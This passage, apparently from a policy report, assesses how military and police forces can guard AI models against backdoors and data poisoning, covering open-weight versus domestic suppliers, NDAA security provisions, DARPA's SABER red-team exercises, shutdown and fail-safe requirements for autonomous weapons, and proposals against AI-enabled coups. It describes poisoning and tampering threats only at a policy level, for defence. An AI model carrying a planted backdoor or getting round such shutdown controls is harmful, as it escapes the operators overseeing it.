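These options overlap, since a domestic company can release its weights. But the choice is often between a closed domestic model and an open-weight foreign one.

A force that downloads an open-weight model can scan it, run it without an internet connection and keep the same version indefinitely, so no supplier can change the model without the force knowing. But an attacker can study the same file, and the force may have no contract with the publisher and no record of the training data. A domestic supplier can accept inspections, vet its staff and face prosecution. But if the supplier keeps the weights on its own servers, the force has to trust the supplier's tests and may not notice when the model changes.

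The US defence policy act for fiscal year 2026 bans certain foreign AI products, such as DeepSeek, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). Matsuoka, by contrast, treats national origin as neither evidence of a backdoor nor a category of technical risk, because anyone who later modifies or distributes a model could plant one. He is right that origin proves nothing about a particular file, but it does affect which government can put pressure on the developer. Crypto AG's customers, for example, had good reason to ask who owned the company. A ban also works only if the buyer knows what is inside a product. Cursor, for example, built its Composer 2 on a Chinese open-weight model.

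The best option is a supplier that the force can hold to account and that hands over the model's weights and their history. If no supplier offers both, the force should prefer an open-weight model for machines that act alone, where being able to inspect and freeze the model matters most. It should get that model directly from the original developer and fine-tune it on data the force controls.

### What US defence law requires

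The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, has two relevant sections. Section 1512 gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a department-wide AI security policy (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). The policy must address model tampering and supply-chain attacks, and set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. The section also ordered a report to Congress by 31 August 2026 on gaps in existing security, including the risks of foreign models.

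Section 1513 deals with contractors and is more relevant to backdoors. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the Pentagon must develop a security framework that covers data poisoning, insider threats and adversarial tampering, and write it into its purchasing rules. The framework applies to weights, training data, source code and the software used to evaluate whether a model is trustworthy. It must draw on existing NIST security standards where feasible.

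The section has two weaknesses. It sets a deadline for a progress update, which Basumallik and colleagues put at 16 June 2026, but none for the framework. It also requires the Pentagon to weigh security against the cost of slowing AI development. Basumallik and colleagues expect the Pentagon to favor speed, citing a January 2026 memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment".

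Section 1533 also requires the department to have a standard way of assessing its AI models by June 2027, and to assess all major systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues point out that "major" means at least 500 users a year, so a target-recognition model used by a few hundred drone pilots might not qualify, though an AI office assistant easily would.

In mid-October, Congress was still considering the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027. The full House had passed one version and the Senate Armed Services Committee another, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). The contents page in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) lists an "artificial intelligence functional bill of materials", which sounds like a form of provenance record, and a section on insider-threat reporting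 for large AI contractors. The Senate version would also require security standards for AI agents, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026).

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes requirements for autonomous weapons that are close to separate authorisation. Operators would have to be able to intervene or shut a system down, and fail-safes would have to allow manual control. The system would keep records of how it selected targets, which could help investigators distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary mistake. The Pentagon's operational test office would check that the weapons work against "adaptive adversaries", although the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds. The House version of the rules is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon.

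### SABER, voluntary guidance and police rules

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is funding field tests of attacks on military AI. Its *SABER* page says that nobody has demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, so the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". The programme is building a red team to attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month programme of repeated exercises. According to AFCEA, a military technology association, the first set tests unmanned ground vehicles and takes nine months, after four months of planning.

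The contracts are small by defence standards. BAE Systems received $3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). The software firm Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May, so its work will run into 2028. SABER should produce much better evidence on whether triggers work outside the laboratory. But its red teams start with systems that others have developed, so the exercises will provide less evidence about how easily an outsider could get into a contractor's training data.

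Advice on protecting the data is voluntary. In May 2025 the NSA, the FBI, the US cyber-defence agency CISA and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain published guidance called *AI Data Security*. It recommends tracking where data came from, checking it against hashes and digitally signing changes. NIST's 2025 classification of attacks on AI, also voluntary, covers poisoning and backdoors and describes possible defences.

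The Pentagon's rules don't apply to police forces. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be protected against data and model poisoning where appropriate, and it counts most face recognition that identifies people at a distance as high-risk. It exempts systems used only for military purposes. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027, so a European police force should check whether they apply to its supplier yet. A force without such a law can still put the same requirements into its contract. A single city has little power over a large vendor, but several forces buying together would have more.

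### What the IAPS and Forethought proposals would add

IAPS recommends four things to the US government: exercises in which intelligence agencies test AI companies' security and private firms try to poison frontier models, voluntary NIST security frameworks, a centre where developers and security agencies share information about threats, and new research programmes on detecting and containing compromised models. SABER covers part of the recommended research, and Section 1513 goes further than a voluntary framework by binding defence contractors. The exercises would fill the most important gap, because they would show whether an outsider can get poisoned data past a real developer's defences, which laboratory studies usually assume is possible.

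Two of Forethought's proposals against insiders would also limit what an outsider could do. One is for governments to buy military AI from several providers. The other is to ensure that no single person can direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Under that limit, an outsider who stole one commander's credentials could misuse only part of the force.

US policy has moved towards the first proposal. Basumallik and colleagues report that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to revise their purchasing so that they can quickly adopt advanced models "from multiple vendors". The memorandum's stated aim is speed, and models from different vendors may still share an origin. On the second proposal, the Senate bill calls for human judgment and responsibility but, according to Liang, doesn't limit how many systems one person may direct.

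Neither Section 1512 nor Section 1513 mentions staged updates or a trusted earlier version, but the Pentagon could add both to its policy without new legislation. Under Section 1513, the Pentagon must also give priority to the most capable AI systems, which favors large language models over the small image models on drones. Those small models may be the ones that act without human approval, so they should get the same protection despite being far less capable.
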